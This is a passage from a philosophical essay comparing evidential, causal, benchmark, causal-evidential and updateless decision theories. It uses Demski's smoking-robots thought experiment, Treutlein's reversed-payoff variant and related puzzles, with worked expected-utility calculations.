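Like the informed robot, CDT uses the same probability of being a smoke-lover for both acts. But under CDT that probability is n, the share of smoke-lovers in the population, while for the informed smoke-lover it is 1.

Vassend's smoking gene example shows why this is easy to overlook. We can hold the gene fixed by finding out whether the agent has it. Or we can do what CDT does, which is to calculate the value of smoking with and without the gene and weight the results by how common the gene is. Both methods recommend smoking in his example because the pleasure is the same either way. But when the hidden fact changes which act is better, CDT's method can recommend an act that the agent would reject if it knew that fact.

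CDT gives an uninformed smoke-lover the right figure only when being killed changes the payoff by the same amount whichever act the robot chooses. In the smoking-robots case, being killed lowers the payoff by 100 whether the robot smokes (from 10 to -90) or abstains (from 0 to -100). In the reversed-payoff case, it raises the payoff by 100 if the robot smokes and makes no difference if it abstains. CDT may still choose correctly when the two changes differ slightly.

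Demski hoped that someone could turn his diagnosis into a formal argument that CDT outperforms EDT when EDT cannot condition on all its inputs, perhaps one that would persuade even an EDT agent. The reversed-payoff case shows that such an argument would need to restrict the payoffs. Requiring equal costs would work, because CDT then makes the same choice as the informed agent at every value of n.

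The same comparison explains why EDT does well in the reversed-payoff case. When smoke-lovers smoke and the exploration rate is 1%, an EDT smoke-lover puts the probability that the hunter is coming at 0.99 if it smokes and 0.01 if it abstains. The 0.99 is close to what an informed smoke-lover would use, but the 0.01 is badly wrong. This error has no effect here because abstaining is worth 0 whether or not the hunter is coming. With the payoffs of the smoking-robots case, the same error makes abstaining look far too attractive.

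Demski later moved towards the view that CDT does not use all the available information when it plans, a point he credits to Tom Everitt. In Demski's later account, EDT treats evidence as influence, and CDT discards the evidence when it removes that influence.

### Is it a mistake to value every state by one utility function?

A defender of the original robots can reply that applying U_L to every state is ordinary practice. For instance, the evidential sum in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision* uses the same utility function in every term. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (2024), do the same even for agents that are unsure of their own utilities. In their framework, the agent's actual utility function gives the value of every possible world, including worlds in which the agent has a different one. They mention in a footnote that a theory could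 instead use a mix of utility functions, as Treutlein's sum does, but they say the difference does not matter for their argument.

The practice is often reasonable. Suppose a woman wants a river to stay clean but suspects she might not really care about it. If she does care, she has reason to count a polluted river as bad in every possibility she considers, including the one where she does not care.

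The case is different if she is unsure what she enjoys. Someone who has never eaten an olive might reason that they will get pleasure if they like olives and none if they don't. They want pleasure either way and are unsure about an ordinary fact, so they have only one utility function. Treutlein's sum is then the usual calculation, and pleasure provides the common scale it needs.

Which sum is right for the robots therefore depends on what the 10 stands for. If both types want enjoyment and differ only in whether they enjoy smoking, they should average. Treutlein's description of his own case could suggest this, since smoking makes his smoke-lover happy. But Demski specifies that the two types have different utility functions and that the decision module contains only one of them. Demski's smoke-lover wants to smoke, and it can apply U_L to every state without formal inconsistency.

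This answers the complaint about the utilities, but a smoke-lover still gives weight to a state in which it could not have the utility function it is using. Isaacs and Levinstein show what can go wrong with an example about beliefs. Jane thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, but she is only 50% confident that this is what she thinks. Someone offers her a bet that pays 2 dollars if her confidence in rain is not 50% and costs her 1 dollar if it is. By her probabilities, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 2 - 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars, so she takes it. But her confidence in rain is 50%, so she loses. Anyone in her state of mind would lose this bet, whereas losing a bet on the rain itself might just be bad luck.

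Isaacs and Levinstein propose a principle, Anti-Futility, that forbids such choices. Under it, a rational agent will not choose A over B if A must lead to a worse outcome, given the agent's actual beliefs, utilities and available acts. They do not discuss Demski's robots, but the principle applies to them easily. An EDT smoke-lover that abstains in the smoking-robots case violates it, because any robot with U_L gets -100 by abstaining and -90 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover that abstains in the reversed-payoff case violates it too, because any robot with U_L gets 0 by abstaining and 10 by smoking. A non-smoke-lover that averages over types and smokes in the smoking-robots case also violates it.

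The proposed solution changes both theories. A "self-confident" version of EDT or CDT ranks acts by the agent's probabilities conditional on its actual beliefs, utilities and available acts, even if the agent does not know them. For a robot with U_L, the probability of L given that it has U_L is 1. Self-confident EDT and self-confident CDT therefore both recommend smoking for a smoke-lover in both cases and abstaining for a non-smoke-lover.

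Isaacs and Levinstein use a version of the Psychopath Button to show that conditioning on the agent's actual state can change what CDT recommends, as well as what EDT recommends. Paul is not sure that he would like to kill all psychopaths, and he thinks that people with this preference are probably psychopaths themselves. Under standard CDT, he should still press the button, but under self-confident CDT he should not, because given the preference he actually has, he is probably a psychopath.

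One objection is that the agent cannot follow such advice from its own point of view. In the reversed-payoff case, a self-confident smoke-lover would smoke even though its own beliefs implied an expected loss of 40. Isaacs and Levinstein quote Frank Jackson's requirement that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind, and they accept that a self-confident agent may be unable to explain what it is doing. They reply that standard theories have the same problem. The recommendations of EDT and CDT also depend on the agent's utilities, so an agent that does not know its utilities cannot work out those recommendations either.

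This reply applies well to Demski's robots, because their epistemic modules could not explain an ordinary choice to smoke. It also shows that the robot as a whole was never missing the information, since its decision module already contains U_L. An engineer could build the decision module to query the epistemic module for probabilities given L without revealing the robot's type to it.

### How far do the two diagnoses agree?

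For these robots, Demski and Treutlein describe the same mismatch. A smoke-lover's utilities depend on its type, but its probabilities are not conditioned on that type. Demski fixes this by conditioning the probabilities on the type, while Treutlein removes the type from the utilities. Either change bases the probabilities and utilities on the same knowledge.

Demski's and Treutlein's diagnoses differ on CDT. The mismatch is present in both EDT's and CDT's expected-utility sums, and CDT escapes its effects only with suitable payoffs. Treutlein's diagnosis is therefore better on this point than Demski's, which treats CDT as the correction for an EDT error.

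Demski's diagnosis covers more cases, though, because an agent may be unable to observe a cause of its act that has nothing to do with its utility function. In the earlier example, the lesion sometimes takes control of a carrier who follows EDT. Even if these agents all know their utility function, so that their sums contain no mismatch of the kind Treutlein describes, they still abstain. An agent that learned whether it had the lesion would smoke. Self-confident EDT would not help, since having the lesion is not a fact about the agent's beliefs, utilities or available acts.

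The absent-minded football fan also shows a limit to Treutlein's expectation that a consistent sum removes the conflict. The fan's calculation is already Treutlein's corrected sum, with four types of fan instead of two types of robot, yet EDT recommends buying a mug and CDT does not. They differ because Demski adds a tiny bonus for the favourite team, which affects the choice without being part of the expected-utility sum. Averaging over possible preferences therefore brings EDT and CDT into agreement only if the agent's real preference does not affect its action in any other way.

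## Can any causal rule handle both cases?

The repairs considered so far change what the robots know or which utilities they use. Another option is to give them a better decision rule. This rule would let a robot use its act as evidence about its type without treating the act as a way to change that type. EDT uses the evidence but also treats the act as a way to change the type, while CDT does neither, and each goes wrong in one of the two robot cases.

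In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) ask the general question of how an agent's own decisions should affect its beliefs about outcomes. If an action makes someone see themselves as a certain type of person, this can change which action looks best to them, and decision theories differ on whether it should.

### Demski's gain rule

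Demski suggested one such rule in reply to Treutlein, in the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. For each act, the robot first updates on performing it, as EDT does. It then keeps its updated beliefs about the causes of its decision and works out how much better the act is than the alternative. Demski calls this difference the act's gain:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) - E(U | a, do(other act))

The robot chooses the act with the larger gain. The rule only makes sense when there are two acts, and Demski himself called it somewhat contrived.

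In the smoking-robots case, a smoke-lover gets:

Gain(smoke) = [10 - 100 × P(L | smoke)] - [-100 × P(L | smoke)] = 10

Gain(abstain) = [-100 × P(L | abstain)] - [10 - 100 × P(L | abstain)] = -10

It therefore smokes. Demski worried that his reasoning was circular, because he had assumed that smoking is good evidence of being a smoke-lover, which is true only if smoke-lovers smoke. He did not need the assumption, because the probabilities cancel and the gains are 10 and -10 no matter how often each type smokes.

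They do not cancel in the reversed-payoff case:

Gain(smoke) = 100 × P(L | smoke) - 90

Gain(abstain) = 90 - 100 × P(L | abstain)

If nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers, the gain from smoking is about 10. Demski thought that the gain from abstaining was 0 and that the rule would therefore recommend smoking here too. Treutlein pointed out that the gain from abstaining is larger. With equal numbers of each type, at most half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers, because smoke-lovers smoke at least as often as the others. The gain from abstaining is then at least 40, so the smoke-lover abstains. Demski agreed that the rule achieves less than he had thought.

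The rule fails because it evaluates the two acts in different situations. Smoking suggests that the robot is a smoke-lover, which makes smoking better by 10. Abstaining suggests that it is not, which makes abstaining better by up to 90. The rule picks the act with the larger margin, even though smoking is always better for a smoke-lover.

Making smoke-lovers more common helps, but it does not get all of them to smoke under the gain rule. Even if every smoker is a smoke-lover, smoking has the larger gain only when more than 80% of abstainers are smoke-lovers too, and each smoke-lover that takes up smoking lowers that percentage. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 robots are smoke-lovers. All 950 smoke under CDT, but only about 750 do under the gain rule. The other 200 then make up exactly 80% of the 250 abstainers, and both acts have a gain of 10. The gain rule was meant to improve on CDT, but it does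 worse in this population.

### Benchmark theory

Treutlein also noticed that the gain rule resembles a theory from Wedgwood's *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013). The title refers to a scene in Tolkien in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf answers that they can only decide what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood takes this "time" to be everything the agent cannot affect, which decision theorists call the state of nature. An agent may wish for a better state, but its choice should depend only on how the options compare within each state.

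CDT already respects this principle, but Wedgwood thinks CDT uses the wrong probabilities. He argues by analogy with belief. Someone's evidence might strongly support the claim "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", but they should not believe it, because believing it would make it false. So they should judge a claim by how probable it is given that they believe it. Similarly, he argues, an agent should evaluate a choice by the probabilities the agent would have given that it makes that choice.

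His theory combines the two ideas. For every state s, the agent sets a benchmark B(s), which in the simplest version is the average utility of its options in that state. It then calculates:

Value(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [U(a, s) - B(s)]

With only two options, the average lies halfway between them, so an act's value is exactly half its gain and the two rules must make the same choices. In the smoking-robots case, smoking has a value of 5 and abstaining has a value of -5. In the reversed-payoff case with equal numbers of each type, smoking has a value of at most 5 and abstaining has a value of at least 20, so the smoke-lover abstains.

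Wedgwood designed the theory for Newcomb's problem and for the Psychopath Button. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes, which has a value of 500, over taking one, which has a value of -500. In the Psychopath Button, if pressing proves that Paul is a psychopath and not pressing proves that he isn't, pressing has a value of -45 and doing nothing has a value of -5, so the theory recommends doing nothing. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, notes that the theory seems to agree with CDT where EDT goes wrong and with EDT where CDT goes wrong.

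Treutlein's reversed-payoff case is harder for the theory than the Psychopath Button, where choosing either act is evidence that the other would have been better and the theory recommends the one that falls short by less. In Treutlein's case, choosing either act is evidence that it is the better one, and the theory recommends the act with the larger advantage. But a smoke-lover has no obvious reason to care how much a non-smoke-lover gains by abstaining.

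The size of these margins can also make the theory give the wrong answer in the cases it was designed for. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* supposes that killing all psychopaths is worth 100 instead of 10 if Paul is not one. Pressing still has a value of -45, but the value of doing nothing falls to -50. The theory therefore recommends pressing, even though pressing is as strong a sign as before that Paul is about to kill himself.

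Wedgwood gives an example in which he accepts a similar result. An agent must take one of two boxes, and a reliable predictor has filled them as follows.

| | Predictor expected Left | Predictor expected Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 100 | 1,000 |
| Take Right | 120 | 500 |

An agent that takes Left probably gets 100 and misses out on 20 more by not taking Right. One that takes Right probably gets 500 and misses out on 500 more. Benchmark theory recommends Left because an agent that takes it misses out on less. Wedgwood finds this acceptable, but he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

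Unlike the gain rule, benchmark theory applies to the absent-minded football fan. With four mugs and the option of buying nothing, the benchmark, or average utility, is -4 whichever team is the favourite. Buying a mug then has a value of 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × (-6) = 13, and buying nothing has a value of 4. These are the evidential expected utilities of 9 and 0, each raised by 4. Whenever the benchmark is the same in every state, the theory agrees with EDT.

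Larger sets of options cause another problem, because adding a terrible option can change the benchmark. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* adds a third option to the Psychopath Button, worth -210 if Paul is a psychopath and -10 if he isn't. The averages become -100 and 0. Pressing now has a value of 10 and doing nothing a value of 0, so adding an option nobody would want makes pressing look better than doing nothing.

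Wedgwood anticipated this problem. He proposes leaving out any option that the agent is virtually certain not to choose, and any option that another one dominates. The new option is worse than doing nothing in both states, so he would exclude it. The critic asks what justifies this exclusion, since the theory itself sometimes ranks a dominated option highest. In one example, the agent and a duplicate each press a red button, a green button or neither, and the agent expects them to choose alike. Without the exclusion, the theory recommends pressing green, even though pressing neither is certain to pay 60 dollars and pressing green always pays less.

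### Ahmed's objection about transitivity

A preference ordering is transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Arif Ahmed argued in *Push the Button* (2012) that if Paul should not press, transitivity must fail in some other case. He considered such a failure untenable and concluded that the intuition against pressing does not refute CDT.

Ahmed's two-button argument, described earlier, shows how benchmark theory can fail. Comparing the options in pairs, it prefers doing nothing to the original button, the original button to the second one, and the second one to doing nothing. Pressing the second button, which is no evidence that Paul is a psychopath, is worth 9 or -91. If there is a 5% chance that Paul is a psychopath, benchmark theory gives the second button a value of 2 and doing nothing a value of -2 or less.

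Wedgwood had constructed a cycle of his own, with three boxes and two possible states.

| | Contents in state 1 | Contents in state 2 | P(state 2 given this choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0 | 900 | 0.9 |
| Box B | 2,000 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Box C | 0 | 1,800 | 0.1 |

Between A and B, the theory recommends A, with a value of 305 against -305. Between B and C, it recommends B, with -710 against -810. Between A and C, it recommends C, with 45 against -405. So whichever box it recommends when all three are available, there is another box it would recommend over that one if only those two were available.

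Wedgwood is not troubled by this. A choice between two boxes is a different situation from a choice among three, and nobody can be in both at once, so an agent needs a ranking only for the situation it is in. Within that situation the benchmarks stay fixed. Briggs made a related objection by comparing the options to voters, which led to an analogue of Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet certain reasonable conditions. Wedgwood answers that his theory considers only how strongly each option supports itself, so it does not count votes of this kind.

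This reply may be enough to defend the cycle, but it does not help the smoke-lover in Treutlein's case. That case has only two acts, so transitivity cannot fail, and benchmark theory still makes the smoke-lover abstain. Ahmed's argument does not settle the case either, because it concerns acts that are evidence that they will cause the worst outcome, whereas a smoke-lover's smoking is evidence that smoking will benefit the agent.

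### Ratifiability

The gain rule and benchmark theory both compare acts across the different situations that they indicate. Richard Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability avoids this by evaluating all the acts in one situation. A choice is ratifiable if, given that the agent has made it, no other act has a higher expected utility. In the notation used here, with the comparison read causally, the choice of a* is ratifiable if

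E(U | a*, do(a*)) ≥ E(U | a*, do(a)) for every act a

Here a* appears to the left of the comma on both sides, so the agent uses the same evidence about itself for every act.

As Demski recalls in his exchange with Treutlein, Jeffrey was troubled that his own evidential theory recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Ratifiability rules out taking one box. Suppose the agent has decided to take one box and is 95% confident that the predictor foresaw it. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 950,000, but switching to both boxes has an expected utility of 951,000. If the agent has decided to take both, it has no reason to switch.

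Sometimes no act is ratifiable. In the Psychopath Button, either decision gives Paul evidence that he should have made the other one. Egan used the case to argue that a rational choice need not be ratifiable, and Wedgwood agrees, because he thinks not pressing the button is clearly right.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, gives a simpler example. A game show host has put 100 dollars in whichever of two boxes he predicted the contestant would not open, and opening box A earns a 10 dollar bonus. A contestant who settles on A expects 10 dollars from A and 100 from B, while one who settles on B expects nothing from B and 110 from A. According to Plommer, such cases raise the questions of whether CDT's advice is correct and how an agent that tries to follow it could ever stop changing its mind. Some philosophers answer by letting the agent randomise between acts. Randomising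 can make a difference in the robots' case too.

### Causal-evidential decision theory

Demski later turned a condition of this kind into a complete decision rule. He reasoned that an agent gets good information about itself when it conditions on the act it is actually going to perform, and misleading information when it conditions on any other act. Under his rule, the agent therefore updates only on its actual choice and then compares all the acts causally.

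He took the idea from correlated equilibrium in game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside signal tells each player what to do, and no player who has heard their instruction would gain by disobeying it. Demski first called his rule correlated equilibrium decision theory. He then renamed it causal-evidential decision theory (CEDT), because many other notions of rationality also require an agent to approve of its choice once it knows what that choice is. The rule is to choose an act a* such that

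a* maximises E[U | a*, do(a)] over all acts a

The act appears on both sides of the rule, so an agent can't simply calculate each act's value and pick the highest. It has to try each act as a*, update on it, and check whether that act is still the best intervention. Every act that passes is an equilibrium. Demski's robots could do this without introspection, because a decision module only needs to get P(L | smoke) and P(L | abstain) from its epistemic module.

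In the smoking-robots case, let q be the probability of being a smoke-lover given a*. A smoke-lover's expected utility is 10 - 100q for smoking and -100q for abstaining. Smoking is better by 10 for any q, so it is the only equilibrium. For a non-smoke-lover, smoking is worse by 1 for any q, so the only equilibrium is to abstain.

In the reversed-payoff case, smoking has an expected utility of 100q - 90 for a smoke-lover, and abstaining has 0. If a* is to smoke and nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers, q is close to 1 and the robot prefers to smoke. If a* is to abstain and the two types are equally common, q is at most 0.5. Smoking then looks worse than abstaining by at least 40, so the robot prefers to abstain. Demski concluded that a smoke-lover may do either. Non-smoke-lovers always abstain.

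But abstaining is the more secure of the two equilibria. It passes the test in any population with equal numbers of each type, while smoking passes only if smoke-lovers already smoke more than nine times as often as the others, which is the condition EDT also needs in this case. A population of CEDT robots that starts by abstaining therefore has no reason to switch to smoking.

In the football mug case, suppose a* is to buy the red mug. The fan is then 95% confident that red is their team. The red mug has an expected utility of 9, buying nothing has 0, and each of the other mugs has about -9.7. Buying the red mug is therefore an equilibrium, and so, by the same reasoning, is buying any other mug. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because the fan then learns nothing about their team and each mug has an expected utility of -5. To match the stipulation that the fan usually buys the right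 mug, Demski has to suppose that some unspecified process selects the right equilibrium.

Demski also considers another kind of self-ignorance, in which a cosmic ray might hit a computer and change the result of its decision calculation. If a certain act is strong evidence of this malfunction, a CDT agent may ignore the evidence, because the malfunction is a cause of the act. Under CEDT, the act cannot be an equilibrium if the agent would want to shut down safely on learning that it was about to perform the act. Demski doubts that this would prevent many errors in practice and thinks engineers should rely on redundant calculations and memory instead.

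In all these examples CEDT permits the act that Demski considers right, and he came to think that CDT was not far wrong. He wrote that a CDT agent can do well if it knows its own act before deciding, has the right causal picture and happens to be in the right equilibrium. The last condition is demanding, because the expectation of a bad choice can be self-fulfilling. An agent that expects to abstain in the reversed-payoff case has good reason to abstain. In the Psychopath Button, CEDT has no equilibrium, because its equilibria are the ratifiable acts and no act in that case is ratifiable.

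### Choosing among equilibria

The obvious solution is to choose the equilibrium with the highest expected utility. In the reversed-payoff case, this gives the result Treutlein wanted. When smoke-lovers smoke and the exploration rate is 1%, the expected utility is 9 for smoking and 0 for abstaining.

Demski suspected that this would bring back EDT's mistakes, because an agent might prefer an equilibrium in which its acts hide bad news. A small change to Treutlein's case shows that Demski was right. Suppose the robots also mind being destroyed, and that destruction lowers their utility by 100 whether or not they smoke. The payoffs for a smoke-lover are then as follows:

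| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | -90 | -90 |
| Abstain | -100 | 0 |

Smoking is still better by 10 for a robot that the hunter will destroy, and worse by 90 for one that survives. CEDT considers only these differences, so both equilibria remain. But smoking now has an expected utility of -90. The expected utility of abstaining is -50 if all the robots abstain, and -1 if the other smoke-lovers smoke, because abstaining is then a sign of being safe. An agent that chooses the equilibrium with the highest expected utility therefore abstains. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover anyway, so a smoke-lover that abstains gives up 10 to avoid a bad sign, as EDT smoke-lovers do in Demski's original case.

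This happens because, when an agent already expects to perform an act, intervening to make it perform the act changes nothing:

E(U | a*, do(a*)) = E(U | a*)

Plommer likewise notes that if an agent is sure it will perform an act, that act's causal and evidential expected utilities are equal. Ranking the equilibria by expected utility therefore amounts to using EDT to choose among the acts that pass the test. This does no harm in the smoking-robots case, because only one act passes for each type.

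Demski also considered choosing the equilibrium with the largest gain, but did not think this rule was obviously correct. The rule fails in the reversed-payoff case without any change to its payoffs. When smoke-lovers smoke and the exploration rate is 1%, the gain is 9 for smoking and 89 for abstaining, so the robot abstains.

### Does conditional causal decision theory reduce to EDT?

Dorothy Edgington proposed another way to combine the two theories in 2011. In her theory, the agent assumes that it performs an act and weights the value of each consequence by the probability, on that assumption, that the act will cause it. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that her theory is equivalent to EDT. He notes that several philosophers had accepted without criticism that it handles both Newcomb problems and Egan's cases.

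He tests it on a version of the Smoking Lesion in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Smoking is worth 1 with cancer and 11 without it, and quitting is worth 0 with cancer and 10 without it. The probability of cancer is 0.6 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who quits. Edgington wanted her theory to recommend smoking, which is better by 1 with or without cancer.

The difficulty is that smoking causes the pleasure of smoking but not a short life. Mohajeri argues that because smoking causes the pleasure, it has a causal influence on the whole consequence "a short life with the pleasure of smoking" whenever that consequence occurs. The probability that smoking brings about this consequence is then the probability of cancer given smoking. Smoking has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5, and quitting has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the theory recommends quitting, as EDT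 does.

Edgington calculated a value of 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting, considering only whether smoking causes a short life and whether quitting causes a long one. Mohajeri objects that this choice is arbitrary, because the same method gives smoking a value of 1 if we ask instead whether smoking causes a long life. He reports that Edgington told him by email that her method was not a proper way to average the outcomes, and that she hoped there was a proper one consistent with the rest of her paper.

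His general argument does not depend on the example:

1. If an act would cause a consequence and the agent performs the act, the consequence occurs.
2. So the probability that an act causes a consequence, given the act, cannot exceed the probability of the consequence given the act.
3. The probabilities of all the possible consequences, given the act, add up to 1.
4. An expected value is a weighted average, so the weights in Edgington's theory must also add up to 1.
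5. None of her weights can exceed the corresponding evidential probability, and both sets have the same total, so they must all be equal.

A defender of Edgington would have to reject step 4. She could measure the value of an act by the difference it makes instead of by an average over complete consequences. But that would be a different theory, and it would need a baseline for the comparison, as Wedgwood's does.

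If Mohajeri is right, conditional CDT gives the robots the same advice as EDT. It would do well in the reversed-payoff case once smoke-lovers smoke, and badly in the smoking-robots case. But his argument does not extend to CEDT. Edgington's conditional CDT evaluates each act on the assumption that the agent performs it, which is why it is equivalent to EDT. CEDT also evaluates what would happen if the agent learned that it was going to do one thing but did another. This comparison makes smoking the only equilibrium in Demski's original case.

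### Overruling EDT only when one act dominates

*Egan and Agents* approaches the problem from the evidential side, proposing a test for when EDT is misleading. The agent looks for a feature that matters to its evaluation and is correlated with its acts but not caused by them. It then holds that feature fixed as a hypothesis and compares the acts. The test is meant to show that EDT misleads in Newcomb cases.

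The robots' type is a feature of this kind. One simple way to apply the test would be to overrule EDT only when the same act is better under every hypothesis. In the smoking-robots case, smoking is better for a smoke-lover by 10 whichever type it supposes it is, so it smokes. In the reversed-payoff case, smoking is better under one hypothesis and worse under the other, so the rule does not overrule EDT, and the robot smokes if other smoke-lovers do. The rule also gives the usual verdicts on Newcomb cases and the Psychopath Button.

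The weakness of this rule is that a tiny change in the payoffs can reverse its recommendation. In Demski's original case, suppose that smoking gains a smoke-lover 0.1 if the smoke-lover survives and still gains it 10 if it is destroyed. Smoking is better under both hypotheses, so every smoke-lover smokes. If the 0.1 becomes -0.1, smoking is no longer better under both, so the rule follows EDT. With equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers then smoke only about 1.25 times as often as they explore, and each loses almost 10. The change affects only an outcome that no smoke-lover can experience. Under CDT, smoking is better by about 5 with either figure.

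CEDT is less sensitive to the change. With -0.1, smoking remains the only equilibrium unless abstaining would make a robot about 99% sure that it is not a smoke-lover. But CEDT does not settle the choice in the reversed-payoff case and has no answer to the Psychopath Button, so neither rule is satisfactory as it stands.

The table gives each rule's advice to a smoke-lover in the two robot cases, to the fan, and to Paul. The robot cases have equal numbers of each type, and the other two use the same probabilities as before.

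| Rule | Smoking-robots case | Reversed-payoff case | Football mugs | Psychopath Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Almost always abstain | Smoke if other smoke-lovers do | Buy a mug | Do nothing |
| CDT | Smoke | Abstain | Buy nothing | Press |
| Gain rule | Smoke | Abstain | Does not apply | Do nothing |
| Benchmark theory | Smoke | Abstain | Buy a mug | Do nothing |
| Conditional CDT, if Mohajeri is right | Almost always abstain | Smoke if other smoke-lovers do | Buy a mug | Do nothing |
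| EDT unless one act dominates | Smoke | Smoke if other smoke-lovers do | Buy a mug | Do nothing |
| CEDT | Smoke | Abstain, or smoke if other smoke-lovers do | Any mug or none | No equilibrium |

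## Would choosing a policy in advance solve both cases?

Under all the rules compared so far, a robot decides whether to smoke when it has the chance. An agent could instead decide at the start of its existence how it will behave in every situation, and then keep to that plan. Some well-known objections to EDT disappear when an agent chooses this way, so Demski considered whether planning in advance would also help his robots.

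### Choosing before the evidence arrives

A policy is a rule that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes a theory invented by Wei Dai. It says the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior beliefs, the ones it had before observing anything. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski calls a decision theory "updateless" when it chooses a policy as soon as the agent comes into existence. An EDT agent chooses the policy in updateless EDT, and a CDT agent chooses it in updateless CDT.

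Choosing a policy in advance can help in a problem called XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor knows whether a disaster is about to strike the agent and whether the agent would pay if it received a letter demanding money. The predictor sends the letter if either the disaster is coming or the agent would pay, but not both.

Suppose the disaster has a 1% probability and would cost 1,000,000, and the letter demands 1,000. An EDT agent that has received the letter knows that there is a disaster if and only if it refuses to pay. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether the disaster happens.

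An EDT agent that chooses its policy in advance compares paying with refusing. If it plans to pay, it will receive the letter whenever there is no disaster, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,990. If it plans to refuse, it will receive the letter only when the disaster is coming, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. It therefore plans to refuse. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) reaches the same conclusion, because the disaster is equally likely under either policy.

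Demski had regarded XOR blackmail as the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT. But updateless EDT solves it, and he thought agents should be updateless anyway, so he looked for a problem that updateless EDT could not solve.

### Why the robots have nowhere to retreat to

Demski claims that choosing a policy in advance does not solve the smoking-robots case. In XOR blackmail, the letter changes the agent's beliefs, and the agent does better by relying on the beliefs it had before the letter came. The robots receive no such information, so when they get the chance to smoke, they have the same beliefs about their type as when they left the factory. Demski concludes that they cannot go back to a less informed standpoint, or at least not to a helpful one.

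The robots observe nothing relevant, so their only policies are to smoke and to abstain. An EDT smoke-lover therefore makes the same calculation as before, but about policies instead of acts, and choosing the policy of smoking is as bad a sign as smoking. If there are equal numbers of each type and robots occasionally pick a policy at random, smoke-lovers again settle at 1.5 times the exploration rate.

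Planning does not help CDT in the reversed-payoff case either. A CDT smoke-lover gives each plan the same value as the corresponding act, so it plans to abstain.

Demski notes that an agent has to choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore. This timing matters in other problems, but the robots can never choose early enough, because a robot's decision module contains U_L or U_N from the start.

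### Can a policy consult the utility function?

One reader of *Smoking Lesion Steelman* objected that Demski's claim depends on what counts as a policy. The reader agreed with him about policies that are self-contained programs, but said a robot might instead choose a program that can consult the robot's utility function when it has to act. The reader thought there would then be an equilibrium in which both types of robot turn themselves into CDT robots. The smoke-lovers would smoke and the others would abstain. Since every robot would have made the same change, the change would not be evidence of a robot's type.

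The reader conceded that there would also be bad equilibria, in which non-smoke-lovers keep EDT and smoke-lovers switch to CDT only some of the time. The reader attributed these to an oddity of the example, in which smoke-lovers have a reason to give up EDT but non-smoke-lovers have none at all.

Demski answered that the non-smoke-lovers have a reason not to switch to CDT. A non-smoke-lover does not know its own type, so it thinks a CDT successor with access to its real utility function might smoke. It would prefer to write a dislike of smoking directly into the successor, but that choice would be evidence about its type, which would probably remove any reason to switch. Demski also considered programs that could switch between the real utility function and a handwritten one, and suspected that a useful choice among them would again reveal too much about the agent's type.

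The reader accepted this and added that the situation gets stranger if the robots do not commit permanently to a policy, because they then cannot trust their future selves.

### Three policies compared

Neither Demski nor the reader put numbers on this exchange. The calculations below compare three policies: never smoke, always smoke, and smoke only if a smoke-lover. The third requires access to the robot's type. The probability of being a smoke-lover is 0.5 whichever policy the robot or its designer chooses.

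The designer in the table values each robot's result by that robot's own utility function, so the utility functions must share a common scale. The other rows show the values a robot would calculate using the single utility function in its decision module.

| | Never smoke | Always smoke | Smoke only if a smoke-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking-robots case** | | | |
| Designer | -50 | -45.5 | -45 |
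| Smoke-lover, using U_L | -50 | -40 | -45 |
| Non-smoke-lover, using U_N | -50 | -51 | -50.5 |
| **Reversed-payoff case** | | | |
| Designer | 0 | -45 | 5 |
| Smoke-lover, using U_L | 0 | -40 | 5 |
| Non-smoke-lover, using U_N | 0 | -100 | -50 |

The designer prefers the type-dependent policy in both cases. This preference does not really need a common scale, because under the policy each type gets the same result it would get if it knew its type, and neither type could do better.

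In the smoking-robots case, however, neither type of robot would choose this policy. A smoke-lover thinks it may be a non-smoke-lover, and U_L gives smoking a value of 10 even then, so it prefers to smoke whichever type it is. A non-smoke-lover thinks it may be a smoke-lover, and U_N gives smoking a value of −1 even then, so it prefers never to smoke.

The figures support Demski's answer to the reader. In this case, a CDT successor that can consult the real utility function behaves as the type-dependent policy requires. A non-smoke-lover values that successor at -50.5 and a policy of never smoking at -50, so it has a small reason to refuse the successor. The reader's figure of zero is correct in one sense, because a non-smoke-lover would get 0 either way. The lost half-point comes entirely from the agent not knowing its type and allowing for the possibility that it is a smoke-lover.

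In the reversed-payoff case, a CDT successor would not help a smoke-lover, because it would still calculate -40 for smoking and abstain. The policy itself has to require smoke-lovers to smoke. A smoke-lover that holds the probabilities fixed would choose such a policy, since it is worth 5 and never smoking is worth 0.

Updateless CDT therefore leads every robot to the act that is best for it in both cases, provided that policies can consult the type. This does not depend on the share of smoke-lovers. For a robot with utility function U, a policy has the value

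n × U(act as a smoke-lover, L) + (1 - n) × U(act as a non-smoke-lover, N)

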